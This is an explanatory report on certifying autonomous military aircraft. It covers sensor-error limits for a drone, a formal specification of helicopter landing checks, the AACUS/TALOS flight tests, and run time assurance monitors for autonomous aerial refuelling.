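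The Navy adapted the scale for automatic carrier landings by having the test pilot rate their confidence in the system. Certification requires a rating of 3 or better. A test team later used the same scale for an autonomous helicopter. In both cases, an experienced pilot must still be on board to give the rating.

Costello tried to do something similar for situational awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The study used AFSIM, a military simulator managed by AFRL, to simulate an unarmed surveillance drone circling in support of troops on the ground. A hostile aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away and flies straight at the drone at 300 knots. When the aircraft is 20 miles away, the drone should withdraw, continuing its work if it can. At 10 miles it should flee, and it may not return. The troops lose their support if the drone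 leaves too early, but the hostile aircraft may attack it if it leaves too late.

The drone has a radar and an infrared sensor. Each measures the other aircraft's bearing, elevation and range, and software fuses the readings into one estimated position, called a track. Costello gave each of the six measurements a typical error of 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for the angles, nautical miles for the range), simulated all 729 (3^6) combinations, and recorded the distance between the fused track and the real aircraft.

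A regression then gave a formula for predicting that distance. At 20 miles, in metres and with rounded coefficients, it is

error ≈ −528 + 57B₁ + 54E₁ + 5R₁ + 55B₂ + 61E₂ − 10R₂,

where B, E and R are the typical errors in bearing, elevation and range, 1 is the infrared sensor and 2 is the radar. A similar formula covers 10 miles. Each explains about 82% of the variation between runs.

Four senior naval officers with experience of such situations helped set the error at which a decision becomes unsound. The track had to be within 800 metres at 20 miles and 400 metres at 10 miles. Costello lowered the limits for predicted error to 727 and 363 metres because the formulas were off by an average of 6% and 9% in 25 further runs. If all six errors are 5, the formulas predict an error of about 582 metres at 20 miles, which is small enough for the decision to withdraw, and 443 metres at 10 miles,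 which is too large for the decision to flee.

The limits work fairly well on those 25 runs. At 20 miles, they reject the three runs in which the track was actually more than 800 metres off and accept the other 22. At 10 miles, they reject all ten bad runs but also seven of the 15 good ones. Those false alarms might keep the drone from doing useful work, but they are safer than accepting a bad run.

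There are reasons to be careful with the formulas. The minus sign in front of R₂ means that a less accurate radar range predicts a more accurate track, which is odd. Costello kept the random errors the same from run to run to make the results repeatable, so the 729 runs seem to share one sequence of random errors, scaled up or down. Another sequence might give different coefficients. The formulas also apply only to typical errors between 3 and 7, and the first one predicts an error of minus 528 metres for perfect sensors.

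The officers' limits are strict. At 300 knots the hostile aircraft covers 800 metres in about five seconds and 400 metres in less than three, and a pilot might well not judge the distance that closely. Costello's limits come from the expert opinion of four officers on one scenario, rather than from measurements of what pilots achieve. The Cooper-Harper scale has a much firmer basis, because many test pilots have used it on many aircraft, and engineers could compare their ratings with the way those aircraft moved.

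Still, the method could help set limits on sensor quality. An official could require the landing software to abandon a landing when its position data fall below a tested standard, much as a pilot does when they can no longer see the ground. But the method covers only the first part of situational awareness, perceiving what is there. The simulated drone doesn't have to judge whether the approaching aircraft is hostile, or whether the troops below need it badly enough to justify staying another minute, because people made those judgements when they wrote the scenario and fixed the distances at 20 and 10 miles.

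## What happened when an autonomous helicopter was judged as an aircraft commander would be?

The Navy reserves some tasks for helicopter aircraft commanders, including landing on unprepared ground. Costello and Xu rewrote the pilots' procedure for this task as a specification that software could follow. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, then examined 21 flights of a helicopter that chose its own landing spots, and showed the results to officers who designate aircraft commanders. The helicopter's software was older than the specification, so the flights don't test the specification itself, but they do test several of its assumptions.

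### What pilots check before they land

Navy and Marine Corps pilots use a procedure called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. A pilot first makes these checks from about 200 feet above the landing zone and keeps making them until the helicopter has landed. Pilots practise this kind of landing in 17 training events, totalling 36 flight hours, before they can become aircraft commanders.

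Size means the room left once the pilot has allowed for obstacles. A tumbleweed does not count as an obstacle because the rotor's downwash will blow it away, but a tall bush does because it can tip the helicopter over if it is under the fuselage. Slope can also tip the helicopter over, because if one skid touches the ground well before the other, the helicopter may roll over that skid. Slope is the hardest item to judge from the air, and commanders often break off an approach because the ground is steeper than it looked.

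A helicopter may tolerate only 5 to 10 knots of crosswind on landing, and in a confined area the wind can shift a lot near the ground. Engines produce less power in the thin air at higher elevations, so the pilot compares the power available that day with the power needed to hover. The pilot also looks for an escape route in case a vehicle or an animal enters the landing zone. If there is none, the pilot will abandon some low-priority missions but may still land for an urgent one.

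### Eight yes-or-no checks

Costello and Xu turned SWEEP into eight assessments and set a limit for each, using a restricted set of conditions for the H-60, the Navy's standard helicopter.

| Assessment | What a zone needs to pass | What the specification takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across | The programmed size is right for the helicopter |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees nose to tail and 2 degrees side to side | The programmed limits are right |
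| Obstruction | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing | The software can tell a threat from a harmless object |
| Wind | 2 to 20 knots of headwind and under 5 knots of crosswind | The programmed limits are right |
| Power | A 10% margin throughout the approach | Somebody has defined the margin correctly |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet | The navigation systems give the right altitude |
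| Way in | A clear route to a hover over the spot | The software knows what the helicopter can do |
| Escape route | A clear route back to the starting point | Somebody has defined the safety limits |

Software that follows the specification first checks that the helicopter has more fuel than it needs to get home. It then picks a zone, runs the eight assessments, flies the helicopter to a hover over the spot and descends, repeating the SWEEP checks on the way. If the zone stops passing the checks, the helicopter flies the escape route back to its starting point. It can then try other zones until it runs low on fuel.

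Eight checks with two results each give 2^8 = 256 combinations, and only the one with eight passes permits a landing. The combinations aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean that one zone in 256 is usable. A big flat field near sea level will usually pass most of the checks. Costello and Xu admit that their list of combinations may look trivial, but they count it as an artifact that a technical area expert could use. The expert can see from it that no combination permits the software to land after a failed check.

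Requiring a zone to pass all eight checks makes the software more likely to reject good zones. Suppose a zone is good, and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. The software will accept the zone with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, so it will reject about one good zone in three. The rule gives limited protection against accepting a bad zone. If the only thing wrong with a zone is a hidden rock, the other seven checks will rightly pass, and only the obstruction check can reject it.

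The translation also removes some of the pilot's discretion, since the software can never accept a zone without an escape route, however urgent the mission. The limits can also reject a good zone. Costello and Xu give the example of an empty football field at sea level in calm wind, where they say the software could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines. Their limits would prevent it from landing there, because the wind check requires at least 2 knots of headwind.

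### What the theorem prover established

Costello and Xu checked the logic with PVS, a theorem prover (a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof). They wrote the specification as ten statements about a zone. Eight correspond to the assessments, and the other two require SWEEP to remain valid during the approach and during the final descent. They then applied the model to 11 imaginary zones. It accepted the one that satisfied all ten statements and rejected the other ten, each of which failed one statement. A separate table shows that the specification is consistent and complete, so every situation it covers leads to exactly one outcome.

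Work like this can rule out mistakes such as a forgotten branch in the logic that lets the helicopter land in a strong crosswind. But the PVS proof that the software will land only in a suitable zone assumes that every check gives the right answer. The proof also could not have revealed the problem with the football field, because the model treats "the wind is within limits" as simply true or false and does not test the limits themselves. Costello and Xu state that they have not formally verified any software, and that the assumptions contain judgement calls that a qualified pilot would have to make.

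Four naval commanders with the authority to designate aircraft commanders saw the specification. All four agreed that it would be enough to qualify software for this landing, provided the assumptions held. That condition is very demanding, because a junior pilot who always knew the right answer to all eight questions would have little left to learn about choosing a landing zone.

### The helicopter and its safety margins

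The flight data came from the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), a five-year programme to resupply Marines by autonomous helicopter. The Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017) describes it as a partnership with Aurora Flight Sciences, which fitted the sensors and software to a UH-1H Huey. Aurora called the decision-making software TALOS. A Marine on the ground operated the helicopter after 15 minutes of training, according to the engineer Siuru. The FAA allowed the flights under an experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified aircraft commander was always on board as safety pilot.

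TALOS mapped the ground with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It marked each patch of the landing area as safe, occupied by an object, too close to an object, or too steep or rough. It left a patch undecided until it had enough data. It estimated the wind by comparing the control inputs with the helicopter's path over the ground. It stopped updating this estimate at 50 feet, although the wind may shift below that height. It did not assess elevation or power, so the trials covered only part of SWEEP.

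The contract required large margins. The slope had to be under 3 degrees, although the Huey can land on 6. The nearest obstacle had to be 20 metres from the centre of the landing spot, although the rotor reaches a little over 7 metres. The software therefore needed a clear circle about 40 metres across, three times the area Costello and Xu's specification requires for the larger H-60. TALOS also treated anything 28 centimetres tall as a large obstacle.

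### Two sets of flights

Costello and colleagues sorted the flights into two groups and judged one group as a developmental test and the other as an operational test.

| | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 11, 2017 to January 24, 2018 | April 29 to May 23, 2018 |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 in the text, 47 in the table of flights |
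| Conditions | Scripted by the test team | A Marine Corps field exercise |
| Standard | The contract's requirements | The safety pilot's opinion |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

To pass the developmental test, the TALOS software had to make at least 25 autonomous landings, a number the researchers chose themselves. It would fail if the safety pilot had to abort any approach because the software had broken a requirement. At Quantico, the test team placed equipment cases in the landing area to see whether TALOS would avoid them. During some approaches, somebody drove a golf cart into the landing area, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. TALOS passed every item the team tested.

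TALOS still chose some poor landing spots. It stopped searching as soon as it found one that met its requirements, and on the first flight it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. The safety pilot took over both times and chose somewhere better. On another occasion, the pilot took over to land nearer to high-ranking Marines who were waiting to see the helicopter, which wasn't the software's fault. The spots near the road and the people are more worrying. They met every requirement in the contract, which suggests that the contract left out something pilots care about.

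### Two departures towards trees

The most dangerous moments came when the helicopter was leaving a landing zone, and Costello's dissertation describes two of them. On December 12, 2017, the day before the final demonstration for senior officials, the helicopter took off from a simulated base at Quantico. TALOS had misjudged the height of the trees ahead, and the safety pilot took over as the helicopter got close to them. On January 23, 2018, TALOS planned a route through some trees, and the pilot had to take over again. Costello writes that this second departure would otherwise have ended in an accident.

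The test team traced both events to a processing delay. The lidar detected objects quickly, but TALOS then took several seconds to add them to its internal height map and plan a route around them. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned towards its departure heading in a hover, because trees that had been outside the lidar's field of view were suddenly in front of it. TALOS could then start flying a route based on a map that did not yet include the trees.

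Aurora added a delay at take-off to give the software time to catch up, and the problem did not recur. The company thought the problem probably arose because it had designed the system for experiments with individual modules rather than for overall performance. A review of each module might well have missed the problem, since the lidar detected the trees and the planner could avoid anything on its map.

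Both events happened on flights that the researchers scored as having no aborted landings, which was correct because the test covered only landings. But a supply helicopter also has to take off. If it took off about as often as it landed, a pilot had to keep it away from trees on roughly one departure in 17 during the controlled flights. Costello gives the two departures pilot quality ratings of 5 and 6, on a scale where higher numbers are worse.

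### Sandbags and brush

At Twentynine Palms, a desert training base, TALOS had to deal with zones that nobody had cleared for it. It did some things very well. On May 8, it resupplied Marines in the field for the first time. Shephard Media's *AACUS enabled UH-1H completes first cargo delivery* (2018) lists the load as 520 pounds of water, petrol, rations and communications gear. A week later, the helicopter landed itself in a full brownout, in which the rotor kicks up so much dust that the crew can't see the ground. Aurora had feared that the lidar would mistake the dust for an obstacle.

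Vegetation caused trouble from the first flight. TALOS evaluated four landing zones and found only two acceptable. The safety pilot thought a Huey could have landed in the other two, though only with close crew coordination and considerable judgement. Later, some Marines asked for water at a brushy site. TALOS classified the brush as a hazard and found nowhere to land, so the pilot landed manually. A qualified pilot would have dismissed some of that brush as harmless.

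On May 14, the helicopter was due to deliver supplies and refuel at a dirt runway. The Marines there had put out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot took over and landed in the right place. The lidar had correctly detected objects on the ground, but the software had no way to recognise them as a signal from the Marines.

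The records of these flights are inconsistent in two places. The text gives 46 landings, but the rows of the table add up to 47. The text also identifies the water delivery as flight 59F125, which isn't in the table. It may be flight 59F124, where the table shows that the safety pilot disagreed with TALOS's assessment of size and obstructions.

A bigger problem is that the researchers did not count the zones where TALOS should have landed but didn't. The table mainly records whether the pilot agreed with the landing spots TALOS selected, so the flight on which it rejected two of four zones has a perfect score. The column for aborted landings counts only those the pilot stopped for safety reasons, so it omits the manual landings at the sandbags and in the brush. Without the number of zones that TALOS considered, nobody can calculate how often it would have failed to deliver.

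### The verdict

Costello and colleagues concluded that TALOS would have passed the developmental test but failed the operational one, because it was "not effective or suitable" for the landing task. They also presented the results to senior naval officers who designate aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that TALOS fell short of what they require of a pilot. It could handle situations that matched its programming but not those that called for judgement.

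This doesn't contradict the four commanders who accepted the specification. They had assumed the software could tell a threatening object from a harmless one, and TALOS often couldn't at Twentynine Palms.

The researchers consulted certification officials and concluded that NAVAIR would not grant a clearance, but NAVAIR made no formal decision. The researchers applied the test categories afterwards to flights that Aurora had made for other reasons. Aurora had built that version of the helicopter as a technology demonstration, under a contract that required wide margins, and never intended it for regular service.

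The same safety pilot flew all 15 field flights, as well as the six at Quantico, so the table measures agreement with only one person. The pilot was probably Jason Jewell, an Aurora test pilot and co-author of the study, whom Defense Daily names as the test pilot at the December demonstration. Other aircraft commanders might have refused some of the zones he considered usable. An Aurora employee had little reason to exaggerate the software's failures, and a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions. Still, a better study would have had several qualified pilots judge the same zones separately, which would also have shown how often they disagree.

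The 33 clean landings at Quantico are weak evidence of safety. Even if they were independent, the 3/n rule allows a failure rate of up to about 9%. Software that failed one landing in 20 would still have about an 18% chance of completing 33 in a row. The landings weren't independent, because they shared a site, a pilot and a test team trying to demonstrate success. The pass mark of 25 would have allowed a failure rate of about 12%. That mark may have been reasonable for deciding whether to continue testing, but it is far too low for a clearance to fly without a pilot.

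The two test results are also a poor basis for a safety decision. TALOS passed the developmental test despite twice flying or planning a route towards trees, because that test covered only the contract's landing requirements. It failed the operational test, which mainly measured whether the helicopter was useful, although according to the researchers none of its decisions in that phase would have created an unsafe condition. An airworthiness official should probably worry more about the trees than the sandbags, since a helicopter that refuses a good landing zone and goes home has failed its mission but hasn't hurt anyone.

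The officers can fairly reply that a Navy clearance covers the mission too, so a helicopter that can't deliver water doesn't meet the standard. Refusing a landing zone can also be dangerous, because the Marines may be short of water in a desert, and every extra pass uses fuel and exposes the helicopter to enemy fire. The people who put out the sandbags may also know something about the nearby ground that the lidar can't detect.

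Engineers could easily make TALOS less cautious, but doing so safely would be harder. If they raised the height limit for obstacles from 11 inches to 20, TALOS would accept more brush, but also 15-inch rocks. Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and suitable training images, so that the software can distinguish a thin bush from a rock. That would probably help, but it would replace a simple height limit, which any engineer can inspect, with learned software that is much harder to certify. Engineers could also teach TALOS to recognize sandbags, but the next unit might mark its landing spot with something else.

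### Autonomous helicopters in 2026

Aurora announced in 2017 that AACUS would move to the Marine Corps for experiments and possible purchase. The Marines do not appear to have bought it, but some of the work continued through Near Earth Autonomy, a spin-off of Carnegie Mellon University. Near Earth supplied the sensors for AACUS, according to AIN's *Aurora Proves An Autonomous Huey Can Work; U.S. Marines Testing Next* (2017). It now develops autonomous flight systems for several larger and newer helicopters.

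One of these is an optionally piloted Black Hawk, which either a crew or software can fly. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports on test flights in Tennessee that included autonomous landings and checks of unprepared landing areas for slope and hazards. TALOS attempted essentially the same task in 2018.

The Marine Corps is running two programmes for autonomous cargo helicopters. Military Times' *Pacific Marines will be first to test-drive new pilot-optional helicopter* (2026) explains that the aviation side would operate the Aerial Logistics Connector, while ground units would have their own aircraft, MARV-EL. The Marines awarded prototype contracts for MARV-EL in April 2026. 45eNord.ca's *Des hélicoptères cargo légers sans équipage basés sur le Robinson R66* (2026) describes one of the two designs, which is based on the Robinson R66, a light civil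 helicopter, and has a $15.5 million contract. The other is Near Earth's version of the Bell 505.

Near Earth is also competing for the Aerial Logistics Connector, with a Leonardo AW139. Its rival is Airbus, whose MQ-72C is a version of the Army's Lakota helicopter. During demonstration flights in Alabama, the MQ-72C rerouted itself around a no-fly zone that appeared mid-flight. A safety pilot was on board but never had to take control, an Airbus director says in TechRadar's *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters*. Rerouting in flight is a real autonomous function, but it is easier to specify than landing in brush because a no-fly zone has exact boundaries, and anyone can check afterwards whether the helicopter stayed outside them.

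The US Army accepted its first UH-60MX, an optionally piloted Black Hawk, in March 2026. The Army has since ordered three more, still for evaluation, according to Chip.pl's *Legenda zimnej wojny uczy się latać sama* (2026). The UH-60MX's autonomy system, MATRIX, is made by the helicopter manufacturer Sikorsky. The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* reports that MATRIX has flown more than 1,000 hours on over 20 types of aircraft and other platforms. Even if one version had flown all those hours without a failure, they would show only that it fails less than about once in 330 hours.

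Sikorsky has also removed the cockpit from a Black Hawk to make the U-Hawk, which an operator commands from a tablet. In October 2026 the company said it was starting flight tests and expected the first flight by the end of the year. It had not announced a customer. The U-Hawk has no seat for a safety pilot, so nobody on board could do what the pilot did when TALOS headed for the trees.

None of these programmes appears to have announced clearance for routine flights in which a helicopter with nobody aboard chooses its own landing spot among troops. The companies have mostly publicised completed flights and say little about how many landing zones their software rejected or how often a pilot took over.

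The Marines may be able to collect better data in 2027, when they plan to try the Aerial Logistics Connector with one of their Pacific regiments. A Marine officer told Military Times that the prototypes will be optionally piloted and very likely not completely autonomous. With pilots on board, the Marines could record every zone a unit requests, what the software decides, and what the pilot would have done.

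## Can officials clear limits on behaviour instead of the behaviour itself?

A flight clearance already consists largely of limits, such as a maximum speed, and relies on a pilot to keep the aircraft within them. Costello and Xu (2023), in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, propose giving that job to a second piece of software. The Navy now tries to establish what a system will do in every condition it may meet, which would take too much time and money for an autonomous system, so Costello and Xu suggest establishing what the system will not do.

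Officials would define a clearance envelope, a bounded set of conditions within which the software may behave unpredictably. They would then need strong evidence that the aircraft returns to predictable behaviour when it reaches the edge of that envelope. Costello and Xu acknowledge that officials would have to think differently, because they would be approving software without knowing exactly what it will do.

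### A trusted monitor around untrusted software

Engineers call the design run time assurance, because the checks that keep the aircraft safe happen during the flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between the controller and the aircraft. For an uncrewed jet approaching a tanker, a simple version works like this:

1. The untrusted controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command, such as speeding up.
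2. A trusted monitor predicts where that command would take the jet.
3. If a trusted backup could still keep the jet safe from there, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead, such as braking.
5. The monitor keeps checking, and can return control to the untrusted controller once the jet is safely inside its limits.

In Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, this cycle repeats ten times a second. The monitor, switch and backup can follow fixed rules, so engineers can check them with the usual software standards. The filter works the same way with any controller, so nobody has to explain the network's weights.

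### When to switch

The mathematics uses two sets of states, where a state is a combination of position, speed and anything else that matters. The constraint set, A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in A, because it hasn't hit the wall yet.

The safe set, S, is smaller. It contains only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within the rules indefinitely. If the vehicle is in S when the backup takes over, it stays in S:

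if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0, where S lies inside A.

The switching rule therefore lets the controller act as long as its next command keeps the vehicle in S, and the backup takes over before a command can move it outside S.

Suppose the jet is flying straight towards the edge of a keep-out zone around the tanker. It is d metres from the edge, closing at v metres per second, and the backup can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. The jet needs v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² metres to stop closing, so it is in the safe set if

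d − v² ≥ 0.

At 4 metres per second, the aircraft needs 16 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from the zone at that speed, it has broken no rule, but nobody can prevent it from entering.

A real monitor has to act earlier. Suppose it takes one second to detect the problem and apply the brakes, and the controller accelerates the jet at 0.5 metres per second squared during that second. The jet covers 4.25 metres and reaches 4.5 metres per second, then needs another 20.25 metres to stop. Allowing for a possible position error of 1 metre, the monitor must act at 25.5 metres instead of 16.

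The calculation also depends on the braking figure. If the jet actually slows at only 0.4 metres per second squared and starts braking at 16 metres, it will enter the zone at about 1.8 metres per second. Engineers can plan for the worst braking and the strongest gusts they expect, but each extra margin makes the backup interrupt more approaches that would have been safe.

Most aircraft have too many variables for engineers to work out the whole safe set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's predicted position and check that it ends in a state the aircraft can maintain, such as a hover for a helicopter or a circling pattern for an aeroplane. Any error in the model matters more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

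### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. Near the edge of the safe set, control may also flip back and forth between them, which wears out the moving parts. A control barrier function gives a gentler alternative. It is a number, h, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the jet, h = d − v², the distance it has to spare. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

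dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where engineers choose the constant k. With k = 0.2 per second, the spare distance can shrink by no more than a fifth of itself per second, so it shrinks ever more slowly and never reaches zero. Out of the permitted commands, the filter sends the one closest to what the controller requested.

In this example, the rule limits the jet's acceleration to 0.2h/(2v) − 0.5. The table shows the effect of this limit when the controller commands an acceleration of +0.25 while the jet is closing at 4 metres per second. Delays are left out, and negative numbers mean braking.

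| Distance to the zone | Spare distance | Highest acceleration permitted | Barrier function sends | Simple switch sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 m | 40 m | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 36 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 26 m | 10 m | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 16 m | 0 m | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gradually. Engineers can raise k to let the controller get closer to the edge before the filter intervenes, but the filter then responds more sharply. They must also choose h so that at least one permitted command always exists, which is difficult for a complicated aircraft.

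### The June 2021 summit

Participants in a June 2021 meeting on certifying naval autonomy applied this design to aerial refuelling. Costello and Adams list participants from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and FAA; from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Aurora Flight Sciences; and from Purdue University, the University of Maryland and the Naval Academy. They met online and discussed an imaginary aircraft, which let competing manufacturers speak openly.

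To refuel, the receiving aircraft pushes its probe into a coupler at the centre of the drogue, the basket on the tanker's hose. Uncrewed aircraft had done this before, in a NASA and DARPA programme reported in 2006 and with the X-47B in 2015, but under interim clearances and with a person in or on the loop. The summit wanted a route to a permanent clearance with nobody in either role, and agreed on this framework:

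- Conventional software uses satellite navigation to bring the receiver to the pre-contact position, 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.
- A neural network then locates the drogue in camera images, and conventional software steers the probe towards it. The receiver may only attempt contact with a drogue inside a "corridor of autonomy", a fixed volume behind the tanker.
- After contact, the receiver pushes the hose in by about 10 feet to start the fuel flowing. It holds its position by satellite navigation, and backs out when it has finished.
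- Throughout, a deterministic monitor keeps the receiver out of a three-dimensional zone around the tanker.

A National Airworthiness Council working group on artificial intelligence endorsed the results, but the framework left most of the certification work undone. Costello and Adams wanted the working group to write criteria and methods of compliance for machine learning, and advised developers to keep the network from learning in service until people had confidence in it. They also recommended a human on the loop as an extra precaution, although the summit had assumed there would be none.

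They suggested inviting NAVAIR's subject matter experts to a future summit, which implies that few or none attended this one. That is a significant gap because a clearance needs those experts' signatures.

### Two envelopes behind a tanker

Costello and Xu worked out the final approach in more detail. A pilot has to bring the tip of the probe within 4 inches of the coupler's centre. If the error is larger, the probe may hit the drogue itself and probably won't connect. The pilot also has to track the tanker and the drogue, which moves about in the airflow, so Costello and Xu propose a separate envelope for each.

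The corridor of autonomy is fixed to the tanker. For an F/A-18 tanker, the drogue is assumed to normally trail 42 feet behind the refuelling pod and 5 feet below it. The corridor is a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet, extending 10 feet forward and aft of the ideal refuelling point. The receiver ignores anything outside the corridor that looks like a drogue, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.

The other envelope, called the "Cone of Happiness", is fixed to the drogue. It starts at the edge of the 8-inch-wide coupler and widens towards the receiver. The receiver may steer itself as long as the tip of its probe stays inside the cone. If the tip leaves the cone, or the monitor predicts it will, the receiver slows down and returns to the pre-contact position before trying again.

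Costello and Xu leave the size of the cone to flight tests. If its radius grew by 2 inches per foot, for example, the probe could be 24 inches off centre at a distance of 10 feet, but only 6 inches off at 1 foot. Pilots similarly accept less error as they get closer.

The cone isn't a safe set in the mathematical sense, because turbulence can throw the drogue sideways and no backup could then keep the probe inside. Leaving the cone will often mean only a missed attempt, whereas entering the keep-out zone around the tanker could kill its crew. An official should therefore ask for much stronger evidence about the keep-out zone than about the cone.

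Costello and Xu report no flight data and did not generate or analyse any other dataset for the paper. They write that flight clearance experts from the Department of Defense, NASA and industry considered the approach a likely way to clear a limited envelope. That is encouraging, but expert opinion is among the simplest kinds of certification evidence. Costello and Xu also write that emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limits and cyber attacks still need work.

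### The ASTM standard

The summit drew on ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), the first industry standard for run time assurance on drones. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets requirements for designers, but a developer who meets them still needs the authorities' approval.

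The standard uses two boundaries. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates the backup. Crossing the outer one means the system has failed. In the refuelling scheme, the edge of the cone would be a trigger threshold, and the edge of the tanker's keep-out zone would be an outer boundary.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. At every operating point, at least one monitor must be able to detect a problem and at least one backup must be able to deal with it:

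coverage = (points that some monitor covers) ∩ (points that some backup covers).

If a monitor works day and night but the backup needs daylight, the aircraft is protected only during the day. The designer then has to build another backup or prohibit night flights.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, their paper on the standard's second edition, that the monitor, switch and backup need the highest level of software assurance if the untrusted function would have needed it. Developers therefore still have to do the most demanding assurance work, but on code that should be smaller and simpler.

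The backup can also be a person. One of the standard's examples is an experimental aircraft with a neural network in its flight controls and a safety pilot who takes over when the network behaves incorrectly. In that sense, the safety pilot on the AACUS helicopter was part of a run time assurance system. The Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning software has flown, combines automatic limits with safety pilots.

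Britain's guidance of October 2025 also suggests a monitor of this kind. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

### A system that already takes control from pilots

The Air Force has used run time assurance in service since the autumn of 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

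In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. These rescues are strong evidence that the idea works, but they don't give a failure rate.

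The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots might turn off a system that interfered. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, later than an alert pilot would.

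The precedent is weaker for autonomous aircraft, because pilots rarely fly at the ground by mistake. Suppose the monitor and backup fail one in every 50 times they are needed. If pilots need them once in 100,000 flight hours, an aircraft will crash this way about once in 5 million hours. If a neural network needs them once in 100 hours, the aircraft will crash about once in 5,000 hours.

To meet NAVAIR's strictest target of one loss in 100,000 hours with that network, the protection could fail no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, many of which could be simulated, which is far more practical than flying 300,000 hours. But the calculation depends on how often the network needs the protection, so officials still need evidence about the network. Hobbs and colleagues and ASTM warn against using run time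 assurance to make up for a poor controller.

Auto GCAS also contains no machine learning, and its designers kept it from activating during landings and aerial refuelling. In those tasks the aircraft has to approach the ground or another aircraft, so pulling away is not always right. Costello and Xu want software to take over these same tasks.

### What the monitor has to know

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure whether the aircraft is within it. Costello and Xu assume that satellite navigation will give the receiver's position relative to the tanker to within 4 inches. That is accurate enough for the corridor and the keep-out zone, but a 4-inch error would use up the entire margin at the coupler. The drogue also moves, so the receiver needs its camera for the last few feet.

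The cone has a weakness because its position depends on where the drogue is, and the proposal relies on the untrusted computer vision system to locate the drogue. Suppose the network places the drogue 2 feet to the left of its true position. The false position may still be inside the corridor, and the monitor may show the probe centred in the cone even though the drogue is not at the end of it. The keep-out zone would still protect the tanker, but the probe could miss the drogue or hit it.

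The ASTM standard partly addresses this by requiring designers to check unassured data before the monitor uses them. They can, for example, compare independent measurements with known physical behaviour. Such a check would detect an error that makes the drogue seem to jump 2 feet between camera frames, but it could miss a steady error of 2 feet. To detect a steady error, the receiver would need an independent measurement, perhaps from a different kind of sensor or a transmitter on the drogue.

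Late data are dangerous too. A monitor using TALOS's map would have detected the trees at Quantico just as late as TALOS did. The standard requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

Run time assurance works best where someone can define the danger as an exact boundary, such as the no-fly zone that Airbus's MQ-72C avoided. It is much harder to apply to landing in brush, because the monitor has to distinguish a rock from a harmless bush to reject a bad spot, and officials wanted a monitor because they didn't trust software to make that distinction. With a simple height limit, the helicopter would reject usable landing zones, as it did at Twentynine Palms. The approach therefore seems better suited to refuelling than to choosing a landing spot.

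### Keeping a way out

The safe set exists only if the backup can always take a safe action. Costello and Xu's helicopter landing specification similarly requires the software to reject any landing zone without a clear escape route.

In refuelling, the escape is to return to the pre-contact position, but that is safe only while the receiver has fuel. Suppose the receiver can spend 20 minutes behind the tanker before it must leave for an airfield, and each attempt takes four minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attempts are independent, all five will fail about once in 3,000 refuellings. In turbulence that keeps throwing the drogue about, the attempts aren't independent, and the risk is much higher.

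Engineers can include fuel in the mathematics, as Hobbs and colleagues do in an example with two spacecraft. The monitor would then send the jet to an airfield while it could still get there. A jet over the middle of an ocean may have no airfield in range, so it has no safe backup if it can't refuel. Pilots face the same problem, and commanders accept the risk for some missions. An official could restrict autonomous refuelling to areas near airfields, or record the risk and ask the right authority to accept it.

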